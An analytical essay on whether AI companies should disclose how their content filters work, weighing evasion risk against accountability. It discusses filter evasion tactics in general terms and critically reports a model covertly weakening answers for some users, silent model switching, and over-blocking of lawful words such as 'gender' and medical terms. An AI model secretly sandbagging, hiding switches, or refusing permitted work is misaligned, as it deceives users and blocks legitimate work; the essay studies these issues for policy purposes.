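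Google listed the safeguards in its model but did not say which risks they addressed or publish how effective they were. Midjourney and xAI got no points for safeguards in the model. Both publish rules about what users may do, but those rules don't describe what the companies have built to prevent violations. The Index appeared in the month when people began using xAI's Grok on a large scale to digitally undress strangers.

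A perfect score would still not amount to an account of coverage. None of the 100 questions is about the languages a filter covers or its miss rate for each kind of content. The question on effectiveness concerns measures applied to the model after training, so a separate content filter may not count. For products, a company gets the point by describing its protection against attacks. As Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows, OpenAI got this point by naming its moderation service, its specialist classifiers and its live monitoring. (CRFM is the Stanford research centre that runs the Index.)

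The scores also depend partly on what companies tell the researchers. OpenAI got no points for explaining how it enforces its usage policy, because its entry mentioned only that the model can refuse to generate an image. Yet its EU report for 2024 describes detection tools, human review, warnings and account closures in some detail. OpenAI also got no points for enforcement statistics, although it publishes figures on its moderation in the EU. The researchers may have had good reasons to discount regional figures, but the simpler explanation is that nobody entered them. If the people who prepare a company's transparency report overlook its legal disclosures, customers and parents are unlikely to find them.

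According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six other companies, including Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are reluctant to discuss risks because good results on capabilities help sell a model, while published risks could lead to lawsuits. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for this information before they buy.

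The Index provides the least information about the filters relevant to the new EU bans. Of the 13 models it scored, only Midjourney's generates images. Adobe declined to take part, and Stability AI did not respond. In 2022, researchers had to reconstruct Stability AI's filter because it was undocumented.

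## Whether disclosure helps people evade filters

Publishing details of a filter can help people evade it. How much it helps depends on which details are published and how many attempts each person gets. Someone who wants an illegal picture would learn a great deal from a list of requests that recently got past the filter, but almost nothing from a list of prohibited categories, because they already know the picture is prohibited.

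### The case for disclosure

People can object to a rule only if they know it exists. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an online discussion, programmers complain that GitHub's code-writing assistant stopped making suggestions in files containing words such as "gender". One worked in the fashion industry, where products are ordinarily classified by age and gender. Another reported the problem as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". If GitHub had explained the filter in even one sentence of its documentation, the programmers would have known the cause and could have argued with GitHub about whether the word should be blocked.

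Disclosure also lets other companies fill gaps in a provider's filters. A firm that builds a Polish travel app on Larkspur, the imaginary photo-editing website, can add a Polish word list if it knows that Larkspur's list is only in English. Larkspur could tell that firm privately, but a provider with thousands of business customers can hardly keep secret what it tells all of them. Regulators can compare companies more easily if they have the same facts about each, but they can demand those facts confidentially, so their needs don't justify public disclosure.

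The public has its own interest in disclosure, because a company can use a filter to block lawful speech for political or commercial reasons. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that disproportionate filters risk becoming undue influence, manipulation or, at worst, censorship. It also describes a considerable gap in monitoring undue restrictions on expression, and calls for stronger oversight and disclosure, especially for finished products such as chatbots.

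European courts have long been wary of prior restraint, the practice of stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In *The digital prior restraint*, Vargas Penagos applies their case law to upload filters, which social media companies use to check posts before anyone sees them. The courts don't forbid prior restraint, and the European Court of Human Rights has called some automatic filtering of clearly unlawful comments desirable. But the EU's Court of Justice requires "a particularly tight legal framework" for upload filters, and the human rights court closely examines whether a system of prior restraint has procedural safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

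A filter on an image generator acts even earlier than an upload filter, since it can stop a picture before the user sees it. The comparison with upload filters is weaker when a company filters by choice, because human rights law mainly binds states, and a company that refuses to draw politicians is not censoring anyone in the legal sense. It is closer when the law requires the filtering, as the EU's 2026 bans in effect do. In either case, an appeal is of little use to a user who gets an unexplained error message and cannot tell whether a rule, a mistake or a technical fault caused it.

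These arguments support publishing the rules a filter applies and the reasons for its decisions. They give much less support to publishing the specific requests that get past it, which an ordinary user doesn't need in order to appeal.

### The case for secrecy

Every filter that scores content misses something, so there is always a gap to find, and closing it can be slow. Developers can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a classifier that misses a certain kind of picture needs new examples and retraining, and retraining may make it worse at something else. For child sexual abuse material, the law may prevent developers from collecting the examples at all.

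Some of the harm is also permanent. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can reliably delete every copy of a fake nude of a schoolgirl once her classmates have saved it.

Publishing a gap in a filter can increase the total harm even if the company closes the gap sooner. Suppose two people a day find a gap on their own and each use it once, and the company takes 200 days to notice and close it. They use it 400 times in total. If a researcher publishes the gap on the first day, the company might close it in 20 days, but if 50 people a day use it in the meantime, they use it 1,000 times.

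If the researcher tells only the company, and it still needs 20 days, the total is 40. A private warning is clearly best if the company acts on it. If the company ignores private warnings, publication may be the only way to get the gap fixed. Publishing the gap would do less harm than silence as long as fewer than 20 people a day used it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Many computer security experts distrust secrecy, a view that goes back to a rule about ciphers. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a short piece of secret information that the sender and receiver share, has to stay hidden. A modern key may be 128 random binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many for anyone to try. If a key leaks, its owners can replace it in seconds and keep using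 the same cipher.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of RSA, a widely used cipher whose inventors published the method. Because the method is public, experts all over the world can attack it and report weaknesses. Cryptographers treat RSA's survival under years of attack as evidence of its strength.

A content filter's decisions depend on its classifier's parameters, which may number in the billions, and on the threshold at which it acts. If the parameters leak, the company cannot replace them as easily as an encryption key. It has to train another classifier, and one trained on the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes. The company can change the threshold quickly, but a stricter setting also blocks more lawful pictures.

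Someone who keeps trying will also soon get past a filter that misses 1 request in 100 by luck, whereas they could spend a lifetime guessing at a good cipher's key and learn nothing useful.

Part of Kerckhoffs's rule still applies. It is advice about design, and a company can follow it without publishing anything, by testing its filter against people who know how it works. If the filter stops them too, a leak would do little harm, but the company should replace a filter that works only while its word list is secret, before the list leaks.

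Some newer classifiers have something a little closer to a secret key. A developer who uses OpenAI's open-weight safeguard models can keep the written policy private and replace it if it leaks. But a policy is much easier to guess than a key of 128 random digits, and everyone who uses the same model is exposed to its mistakes.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, tried to work out when secrecy is justified. Swire (2004) explained in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* that one way to frame his research was to ask how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography. Programmers had the slogan "there is no security through obscurity", while the military had "loose lips sink ships".

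In a 2004 article, Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. The table lists the four resulting cases, with added examples from content filters.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: how a filter used in thousands of apps works | Information sharing: a new gap that affects several companies' filters |
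| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: the fact that a filter blocks child sexual abuse material | Military: how many blocked requests lead to a suspension |

Swire judged how well secrecy protects a defence by considering how often people can attack it, how much they learn from each attack, and how easily they can share what they learn.

His main illustration of repeated attacks is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who has seen the pit will walk around it, so a hidden trap becomes less useful the more often people can attack. Attacks on software take little effort, and so do attacks on filters, since typing another request takes seconds. Unless a provider limits attempts, this factor favours openness, because people will find the gaps anyway.

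Attackers learn more from a safeguard when they can see it working. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can film any number of trespassers without any of them noticing. A refusal is like the pit because the user knows at once that a request has failed and can try another, while monitoring an account for suspicious patterns is like the camera. A provider can therefore gain a lot by keeping its monitoring signals secret, even if users can easily work out which words it blocks.

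Defenders can also make what attackers learn less useful by changing the defence. Swire suggests moving the pits at random, so that an old map no longer helps. A provider could train three classifiers and choose one at random for each request. A wording that gets past only one of them would work about one time in three. But lawful users would get inconsistent results, and any request that all three classifiers miss would still get through every time.

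An attacker who finds a way past a defense can share it with everyone else. Swire compares hackers to video game players, who post the solution to a difficult level online so others don't have to work it out. But he found from interviews with security experts that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow instructions they don't understand and give up when one step fails. The same is probably true of many people who try to misuse an image generator, so even imperfect secrecy could stop a good share of them.

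Swire then argues that openness can improve defences over time, because outsiders find faults and the threat of exposure gives the owner a reason to repair them. It also makes the owner more accountable, for example for obeying the law. But once defenders have repaired everything they can, publishing a remaining flaw helps only attackers. Some gaps in filters cannot be repaired, at least until better classifiers exist.

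Disclosure also helps defenders more when many outsiders need to install a fix, and nobody can reach only the trustworthy ones, than when one organisation can order the fix itself. Larkspur can change its own website in an afternoon without telling anybody. Juniper, the imaginary group with the downloadable image generator, has to reach every developer who uses its model, so any warning it sends will probably become public.

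### Objections to the model

Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the model but thought Swire underestimated how hard it is to know what attackers learn. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, such as assuming that a secret will hold for weeks when it will hold for a day. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. Shostack also pointed out that attackers need only enough information to start, and can work out the rest by trying. Swire replied that, to the extent this is true, there is less reason to keep things secret.

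The objection applies strongly to filters. A provider can count blocked requests, but it cannot see what people say in private chat groups, and a request that gets through may look ordinary in its records. The provider is therefore likely to overestimate how much about its filters remains secret.

Barry Fitzgerald replied to Swire on a security mailing list that Swire had exaggerated the conflict between programmers and the military. Advocates of open software, he wrote, want to inspect the programs that people distribute to them, and have never demanded that organisations reveal what they keep for themselves. By that standard, people who download Juniper's model should be able to inspect its filter, but Larkspur's visitors would have no such claim. The standard is sensible for software, but it leaves out the argument from free expression, since Larkspur's filter limits what its visitors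 can make whether or not they hold a copy.

A company may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to evasion. Swire separated security motives from competitive ones, such as protecting trade secrets, in a later article described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. His 2001 draft had warned that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society. A company's claim that disclosure would help evaders therefore deserves more trust when the company can explain which detail they would use and how.

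### How many attempts a person gets

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of finding a gap in a filter, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the provider bans the account after 10 attempts, the chance is under 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

Now suppose the provider publishes a detail that raises the chance of success to 20% per attempt.

| | Detail secret (1% per attempt) | Detail published (20% per attempt) |
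|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 9.6% | 89% |
| 300 attempts | 95% | Almost 100% |

Publication makes success about nine times as likely for the person with 10 attempts, but makes little difference for the person with 300, who would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. Secrecy therefore helps most where a provider can limit attempts. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* similarly describes Swire's conclusion that secrecy doesn't help much when attackers can probe a system easily, but makes more sense when probing is difficult or impossible.

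People can get around the limit by sharing results or using several accounts. If 30 people each make 10 attempts and share their results, they have made 300 between them, and the chance that at least one finds a gap is again 95%. One person with 30 accounts has the same chance. To enforce the limit, the provider also has to recognise attempts to evade the filter, which is difficult when they resemble ordinary requests. And people learn from their failures, so their chance of success may rise as they continue, even if the provider publishes nothing.

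A user who downloads a model can try as many requests as their computer can process, and nobody can close their account. They can often inspect the filter too, as researchers did when they reconstructed the hidden concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter. Juniper would gain little by hiding how its filter works, and the developers who rely on that filter would lose information they need.

### Publishing research that people could misuse

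Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined the similar question of whether publishing AI research does more to help or to prevent misuse. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, including that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

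Shevlane and Dafoe objected that these arguments rely on features of software that other fields may lack. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. They contrasted this with a method a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world.

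A company can repair a filter on its website for every user at once, as it can with the website's code, but the repair can be difficult and is seldom complete. Retraining might reduce a filter's miss rate from 12% to 3%, whereas a good software patch stops a particular attack completely.

Publication helps attackers only if they don't already have the knowledge and are able to use it. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it themselves. For a filter, the number of people in this zone depends on the form of the information. Only a few specialists can use a mathematical paper on classifier errors, but anyone who can copy text can use a phrase that reliably gets past the filter, even if they could never have found it themselves.

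Knowing how a defence works can also help people defeat it. Shevlane and Dafoe mention Grover, a system built at the University of Washington that both wrote and detected fake news articles. When its developers removed every article the detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The detector improved again only after they trained it on many of those articles. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make detection systems freely available.

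They tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument has limited implications for filters, because they considered only the security effects of openness, leaving out over-blocking and censorship, and wrote mainly about new scientific knowledge. If a provider disclosed that it checks finished pictures but not written requests, it would be revealing something a user could learn in a few minutes.

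They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every tester who found a working phrase posted it because others would find it too, providers would never have time to fix anything.

### Three lists that did not stay secret

GitHub, Midjourney and OpenAI each used lists of blocked words or names without publishing them. In all three cases, outsiders learned at least part of the list.

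GitHub's list is the most fully known. In 2021, the year Copilot appeared, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University found that Copilot contained a coded list of 1,170 words. NYU's *Banned* reports that Copilot would neither respond to these words nor produce them. The list included offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

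The discovery showed that the filter blocked specific words regardless of their meaning. Copilot would not help complete a list of countries that included Israel, but an insult written entirely in ordinary words could get through. A customer choosing a coding assistant would have found both facts useful.

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, would not make the image generator's restricted terms public, according to Techdirt, but users could learn many of them from its refusals. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) quotes a message telling its reporter that the word "abortion" was banned. Julia Rockwell, a data analyst who wanted a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ, found other blocked terms and sent them to MIT Technology Review. Midjourney blocked words for the reproductive system and "speculum", an instrument for gynaecological examinations,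 but allowed "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope".

The list also blocked too little, since the reporter still obtained gory and sexualised pictures on the same subjects. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that blocking prompts this way produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Holz replied that he was testing a replacement that would not depend on banned words.

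One openly political entry in Midjourney's filter blocked pictures of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that he was then the only world leader the company blocked. Holz wrote that the company wanted to "minimize drama" and that satire of Xi could endanger users in China. The company had introduced the rule the year before, so it applied for months before most users could have known about it. Stanley-Becker and Harwell's *Trump, the Pope and Yoda* described a very small company with unchecked authority over how people used its tool. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that Midjourney later began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump too.

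Holz's concern for users in China may have been sincere, and some people will find it persuasive, but they could weigh it only after the rule became public. Publishing the rule also would not have helped anyone evade it.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to produce certain names. Willison (2024) lists David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output, and suggests that Hood's name was added first, in 2023. Hood is an Australian mayor who took legal action after ChatGPT generated a false claim that police had arrested him for bribery. Several of the others had also complained of false statements about them.

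The filter blocked the names in any context, whether the statement was true or false. It worked in the ChatGPT apps but not in the service OpenAI sells to developers, so a business customer would have been wrong to assume that both had the same protection. *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that OpenAI would not explain the blocks, so outsiders had to guess. Sandra Wachter, who studies the ethics of technology at Oxford, told the Deccan Herald that legal risk might be the reason.

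These cases show that a list of blocked words is hard to hide in a popular product. Secrecy delayed discovery, by a year or more for Hood's name, but ordinary users found much of what Midjourney and OpenAI had concealed just by using their products. The cases don't show that secrecy always fails, because undiscovered lists can't be among them. All three cases also involved simple lists. A classifier's weak points are harder to map because no single word accounts for them.

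The filter details that became public were mostly of interest to lawful users. They showed that the companies had blocked medical terms, political words and the names of people who had complained. Little of this information would have helped anyone make illegal material, so the argument that disclosure helps people evade filters was weak for the entries that drew the most criticism.

### Classifiers and rules that companies have published

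Several companies have since published much more than a word list. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's safeguard models and read how they work. Outsiders can measure the models' errors, and small companies get a filter they could not have built. But anyone can also test requests on their own copy, where no provider can count the attempts. If a website uses an unmodified public classifier as its only filter, its limit of 10 attempts loses most of its effect. The website should add an unpublished filter or retrain its copy on its own examples.

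In 2025, Anthropic published a paper explaining the general method behind its classifiers for information about weapons and how it trained them, but it has not published the classifiers themselves. People who tested the 2026 version could have read that paper, yet they found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This suggests that a company can describe a good filter in some detail without making it useless. The result doesn't rule out that the paper helped the testers, because the newer version differed from the published one and no comparable group worked without the paper.

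GitHub has published the threshold for its copied-code filter, which is 150 characters. Few customers who turn the filter on have a reason to evade it, because they could be sued for using copied code. A published threshold for a nudity classifier would reach many more people who want to evade the filter.

### Which details are worth hiding

The table sorts details of a filter that a company runs on its own computers and whose users it can suspend.

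| Detail | Value to an evader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited categories and the written rule for each | Low | Evaders usually know that what they want is prohibited |
| Whether the filter checks requests, uploads or finished output | Low | A few ordinary requests often reveal it |
| Blocked political topics and public figures | Low | Lawful users run into these blocks by accident |
| Overall error rates | Low | An average doesn't show where the misses are |
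| Miss rates for each language or narrow type of content | High until the company closes the gap | They point to the weakest place |
| Exact thresholds and the classifier's parameters | High | They let people prepare requests without using up attempts |
| Requests that got through | High | Anyone can copy them |
| Signals and limits that lead to a suspension | High | People could stay just below them |

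A list of the categories a filter checks can reveal which ones are missing. But hiding a missing category achieves little. If a filter doesn't check for violence at all, anyone who asks for a violent picture will get one. The list might still draw people from other products, which is a good reason to add the missing check before publishing it.

Partial gaps are harder to decide about. Someone who writes English and Polish but doesn't know that Larkspur's safeguards are much weaker in Polish might make ten attempts in English, with about a 4% chance of at least one success. If Larkspur published both failure rates, that person would switch to Polish and have a 72% chance. A firm choosing software for Polish customers needs the same two rates, and an average would badly mislead it. Once Larkspur has brought the Polish rate down to the English one, it can publish both with little risk.

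## Ways to report coverage without publishing the gaps

Larkspur, the imaginary photo-editing website, can publish some details about its filters and withhold others. It can name the content it blocks but keep its thresholds private, or give a range instead of an exact miss rate. It can also tell business customers more than it tells visitors, and wait to disclose a weakness until it has fixed it. Large companies already do some of this in their developer manuals.

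### Categories and written rules

Microsoft publishes the rules for its content filter for AI models on the Azure cloud service. The filter sorts text and images into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each item's severity as safe, low, medium or high. The documentation lists what belongs in each grade, with examples. Customers choose the grade at which the filter acts, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default for all four categories.

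A customer can predict some of the filter's mistakes from these rules alone. Neutral historical references to the Holocaust count as medium violence, so a company that makes history courses can expect the default setting to block some of its lessons. For images, the high grade of the sexual category includes both hard-core pornography and child sexual abuse. A customer who turns this category off to allow explicit pictures of adults also loses the filter's protection against abuse images, and needs another tool for those.

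Someone looking for abuse images gains little from the same page, because it does not reveal which apps have turned the category off.

Publishing rules also lets outsiders find errors in them. Microsoft's page appears to have swapped the descriptions of two filter settings. It describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive, though it blocks the most content, and the "high" threshold as the most restrictive, though it blocks only the most severe content. A developer who relied on these descriptions when building an app for children would choose the weakest filter.

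### Languages and media

Microsoft trained and tested the filter's text models in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The list leaves out 18 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Polish. Microsoft warns that accuracy may vary in other languages and tells customers to run their own tests. It also says that categories customers define currently work well only in English.

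The list is worth publishing because it shows firms with Polish customers that they have to test the filter themselves. It also gives evaders somewhere to start, but they learn only that Polish might be a weak point.

Companies can be just as open about which media they check. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that Google's classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material checks images in requests to Anthropic's models but not the models' outputs, and that Anthropic's own filters are separate. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company's classifier for abuse material checks every upload and every image its models generate. These descriptions show customers which stages have a check without revealing to evaders what the classifiers miss.

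### Error rates in bands

Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* mentions a "chance of extremely rare false negatives" for one of its safety options. That could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Exact miss rates for each language would be more useful to customers, but also to people trying to evade the filter.

A company could instead publish a band for its miss rate, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 5%, or above 5%. The band should depend on the highest miss rate that the test results plausibly allow, so that a company cannot get a good band by testing very little. Larkspur's 2 misses in 500 English tests allow a true rate of up to 1.3%, which puts English in the 1% to 5% band. If Larkspur ran 2,000 tests and missed 8, the measured rate would still be 0.4%, but the upper limit would fall to about 0.7% and English would move to the 0.1% to 1% band.

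Suppose Larkspur now works in 20 languages, with a miss rate of 12% in Polish and 0.4% in each of the others. It could publish the band containing its highest miss rate without naming the language. The table shows how much each version of the disclosure would help someone who makes ten attempts.

| What the person knows | What they do | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Writes only in English | 4% |
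| One unnamed language is weak | Picks a language at random each time | 9% |
| Polish is weak | Writes only in Polish | 72% |

If the provider reports the band without naming the language, customers learn that a serious weakness exists, and this harms security far less than naming Polish would. It works less well for a service with only two languages, because an evader can try both.

A company can also rank its error rates without giving figures. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company charges developers for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, to discourage mass attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in categories with few false positives, including biology but not cybersecurity. Developers can infer that the cybersecurity classifier probably makes more mistakes. But the page refers to low "volumes" of false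 positives, and a classifier that rarely refuses a request can have a low volume even if a large share of its refusals are wrong.

### Thresholds, word lists and known failures

Customers need to understand a filter's settings, but they rarely need the exact score behind each one. Microsoft describes what low, medium and high mean without giving the numerical boundaries. According to Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, developers using this image generator can request scores in categories such as violence and pornography, but Google rounds them to one decimal place, gives none for blocked pictures, and withholds the scores of some sensitive filters. Developers still get a rough idea of how close a permitted picture came to the limit, but an evader would find it harder to tell whether a small change in wording had helped.

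A word list can be split in a similar way. Larkspur could publish the entries that lawful users are likely to run into, such as medical terms and politicians' names, so users could object to them. It could withhold the coded terms that offenders use, because offenders who knew a term was listed would switch to another.

When a filter has a known failure, customers mostly need to know the consequences and how to handle them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* discloses that if the Azure filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response includes an error message. Developers can then program their apps to withhold any response with that message. Someone trying to evade the filter learns that outages happen but can't predict the next one from this disclosure.

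### Developers, researchers and regulators

When Google's filters block something, Google gives developers a numerical code for the reason. It also lists these codes for its newer Gemini image models. Most categories have separate codes for blocked requests and blocked pictures, so developers can tell which check to investigate.

The forum post *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity* describes a developer's request for a close-up of "John Smith", which returned an error with the code 29310472. Google's table lists this code for requests that include a celebrity, so the developer could have tried another name. *Vertex API image safety might be bugged* describes a harmless magazine cover that Google's service repeatedly blocked, giving only the reason "IMAGE_SAFETY". The developer tried a few dozen times without finding out what was wrong.

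Filter codes do not record every refusal. When a Gemini model itself refuses to make a picture, it usually returns a text explanation, and the system marks the response as normally completed. A developer who counted only the codes would underestimate how often users were refused.

Anyone can read these manuals, including people who want to evade the filters. To give developers more detail than evaders get, a company needs a contract with a confidentiality clause, and even then it should expect leaks. It can limit the damage by giving each customer only the results that customer needs. The Polish travel firm, for example, would get only Larkspur's Polish results.

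Vetted researchers could see more, including complete results for every language, if they agreed to report new weaknesses privately first. AI companies already vet some users for other purposes. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for its cybersecurity programme applies only to a particular person or service, project and model. Anthropic has similar programmes for security and biology. Both companies' programmes give approved users less restricted access rather than information about the filters, but they show that companies can check who is asking and why. An independent body should decide which researchers qualify, because a company that chose them itself could exclude its critics.

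Regulators need the exact results and the test methods, but not necessarily their own copies of requests that get past a filter. Inspectors could examine those requests at the company's offices.

### What to tell a user after a block

An app that requests four pictures from Imagen may receive only two, because Google's system omits blocked pictures without explanation unless the developer has asked for reasons. The user may think the app is broken. Withholding the explanation hardly hinders people trying to evade the filter, since they can also see that two pictures are missing.

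A user who gets a generic refusal at least knows that the service is working. One of OpenAI's messages is "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says on its help page that a safety notice does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation of its rules. But a user who sees only the message doesn't know which rule was involved, or whether changing the request would help.

Anthropic's system for developers gives most refusals a reason code, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. Some refusals have no category, and according to the documentation, this is permanent. A code is especially useful when the user did not write the material that caused the problem. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads. A notice that the problem was in an attached file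 could save the user a long search.

Most people who read such notices may be lawful users. In the earlier example of 10,095 blocks, a vague notice would inconvenience about 100 lawful users for each person who wanted something illegal. The balance changes for someone who has triggered dozens of blocks, so the service could give that person less detail.

A reason is most valuable when the user can appeal. For example, Larkspur could tell the surgeon whose picture of a consenting patient it wrongly blocked, "This picture appears to show a real person's intimate parts, and we have no record of that person's consent. You can ask for a review." The surgeon would then know to ask the patient to confirm consent. The same notice might encourage someone else to forge a consent form, so Larkspur would have to contact the person in the picture to verify consent. The notice should not include the classifier's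 score or the number of attempts left before a suspension.

For suspected child sexual abuse material, a brief notice is usually better, because a detailed one could warn an offender to destroy evidence. Users still need a way to appeal, because a mistake could close an innocent parent's account and lead to a police report. Appeals give evaders little help because a person reviews each request, but that review requires staff. OpenAI lets customers suspended from its cybersecurity models ask support staff to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

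### Switching models without telling the user

Some companies pass sensitive requests to another model. The user gets an answer, but it may be worse, and they may not realise that the model has changed.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI gave the example of a user showing signs of acute distress, and said that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

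Later that month, paying subscribers accused OpenAI of secretly switching them to inferior models. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". He said the switching was meant to handle "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted was broader than acute distress.

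OpenAI had therefore disclosed in general that it switched models, but it did not notify users each time. Telling users only when they ask is weak disclosure, because people who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask. OpenAI might reasonably have worried that a notice about distress would upset someone already struggling. A small label with the model's name would have avoided that problem.

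OpenAI has since become more open about some model switches. Its *Cyber Safety* page explains that the company sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Developers could see the change in their request logs, but when OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of one app showed on-screen notices. For GPT-5.6, released later in 2026, OpenAI shows a message during extra safety checks and lets the user choose a faster, less capable model. It promises not to switch models silently "through this control", but the promise doesn't cover other controls.

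Anthropic went further than silent switching when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document published with the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and the company apologised and reversed the policy within about a day.

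Willison (2026) quotes a serious argument for secrecy from Anthropic in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which Anthropic said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

But a hidden safeguard harms the users it wrongly affects more than a refusal would. A programmer who is refused can look for help elsewhere, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks. The safeguard also harms the users making the other 99.97% of requests, because they can't be sure that a poor answer is unintentional. Quietly weakening an image generator's output would also achieve little, since users can see whether they got the picture they wanted.

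Anthropic's apps now show a notice when they switch models and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, and the conversation then pauses instead. Developers who use Anthropic's models directly have to turn switching on. After a switch, the system may send later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Those answers include the model's name but no marker of a switch, so an app that checks only for the marker could fail to tell users that the replacement model wrote them.

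### Publishing after a repair

Anthropic's argument about time supports delaying disclosure, but not indefinitely. Software researchers often handle the same problem by setting a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw to the maker, which product was affected and when the deadline would end, without describing the flaw.

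Companies could adopt much of this for filters. After discovering the Polish weakness, Larkspur would immediately tell its regulator and the customers who depend on Polish. It would tell the public that it had found a weakness and when the 90 days would end. Once it had fixed the weakness, it would publish the language, the type of content, and the miss rates before and after the fix.

If Larkspur has not repaired the filter by the deadline, it should have to name the affected language and turn off clothing edits for requests in that language until the filter works. This would give it a strong commercial reason to finish on time, and the announcement would give evaders nothing to use. When a deadline passes, Project Zero may publish technical details of an unrepaired flaw, partly to put pressure on the maker. Publishing requests that still produced intimate pictures would put the same pressure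 on Larkspur but harm the people in the pictures.

Requests that get past a provider's filter should stay private even after the provider fixes it, because they may also get past other companies' filters. Juniper, the imaginary group with the downloadable image generator, may never be able to publish them safely, since people can keep using old copies.

### A disclosure sheet for Larkspur

The sheet below describes Larkspur on 1 October, a month after the company found the Polish weakness. The sheet assumes that Larkspur has tested 500 requests for intimate pictures in each of its 20 languages.

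| | Public | Customers under contract | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked content | Intimate pictures without consent, sexual content involving minors, hateful slogans; the written rule for each | The same, with borderline examples | The same, with instructions for human reviewers |
| Where filters act | Written requests and finished pictures | Reason codes; a warning if a filter is down | Supplier and version of each classifier |
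| Languages tested | All 20 for intimate pictures, only English for slogans | The same | Number of tests in each language |
| Intimate pictures missed | Most languages 1% to 5%, worst language above 5% | The band for each language the customer uses | Exact results, including 60 misses in 500 Polish tests |
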